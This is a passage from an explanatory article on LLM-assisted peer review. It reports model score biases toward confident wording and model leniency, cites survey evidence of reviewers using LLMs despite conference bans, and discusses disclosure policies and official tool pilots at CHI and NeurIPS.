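| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

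All six models favoured the confident version. Claude did so most consistently, even though its scores were the closest to the human ones. Both can be true because Claude scored the confident versions only about 0.4 points higher on average, while its scores typically differed from the human average by about 1.2 points. A bias of that size hardly shows in an agreement figure, but it can decide the outcome for papers near the threshold.

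A model's leniency affects how much harm its bias does. Gemma and Qwen have strong biases, but these almost never change a decision because both models score nearly every paper far above the threshold. Leniency is the most visible problem with these models, but correcting it by calibrating their scores to the human average would put many more papers near the threshold, where the biases would change more decisions.

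The models mostly penalize heavy hedging, so "reward for confidence" may not be the best description of the bias. The cautious versions scored lower than the originals with all six models, but the confident versions scored clearly higher with only two (GPT-5.5 and Gemma). The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions were much closer to the originals. A reader might also reasonably take a hedged claim for a weaker one, although the study's automated checks suggest that the content stayed largely intact.

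The study found much less evidence of bias over language proficiency. No model showed a statistically significant preference between versions with features typical of native and non-native English. This is good news for authors who write in a second language, but both versions were grammatical and of publishable quality, so the result doesn't cover papers with language errors. The study also didn't compare the models with human reviewers on this question, and human reviewers may have similar biases. It cites preliminary evidence that they rate identical content lower when the English seems non-native.

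### When nobody knows the configuration

An author who receives a low score from an unknown LLM can't tell whether the paper is weak or the model is strict. If a conference reviewed every paper with the same configuration, as AAAI did, the model's strictness would at least affect all authors equally.

When reviewers use LLMs privately, the effect on a paper's score depends on which model they use. Suppose one of a paper's four reviewers copies a score from Qwen3-VL, and one of another paper's four reviewers copies a score from GPT-5.5, which is about 4.5 points stricter on average. If the papers are equally good, the first paper's average score will be about 1.1 points higher. An area chair can't correct for this without knowing which reviewers used which model. Many papers may be affected. If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews flagged as fully AI-generated were spread at random, 61% of papers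 with four reviews would have at least one.

Banning LLMs has not prevented their use. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigned each reviewer to a policy that either prohibited LLMs or allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly disallowed. The true rates may be higher, because some reviewers may not admit to breaking the rules. Baumann and colleagues note that ICML's own detection method flagged only about 1% of all reviews for breaking the ban.

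Reviewers were assigned to the policies partly at random, and the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who copy an LLM's score. The permissive policy didn't allow that, and many reviewers in both groups ignored their instructions, which makes the groups more alike. An average effect near zero could also result from changes in both directions, with lenient models helping some papers and strict ones hurting others.

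Disclosure would help with official reviews. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts, model versions and integration details of any AI tool they use. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting AI tools for its 2027 edition and has published an explanation of what they do and how humans remain responsible (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*).

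Publishing the exact configuration lets authors test their papers against it before submitting. But secrecy is weak protection if edits that raise one model's scores also tend to raise those of others, and it leaves honest authors unable to challenge a bad review. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the model and its known biases in advance and publish the full prompt after the decisions. There is no reason to delay publishing the prompt if the system only gives feedback.

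Private use needs a different remedy, because reviewers won't disclose what they aren't supposed to do. One option is to offer them an official tool, which NeurIPS is testing in 2026 with reviewers and authors who consent. Each review is randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no assistance, free use of an LLM built into the reviewing site, or use of the same LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The site logs every exchange, so the organisers can see what reviewers asked the LLM. Comparing free and guided use should show how much reviewers' own prompting affects the quality of their reviews.
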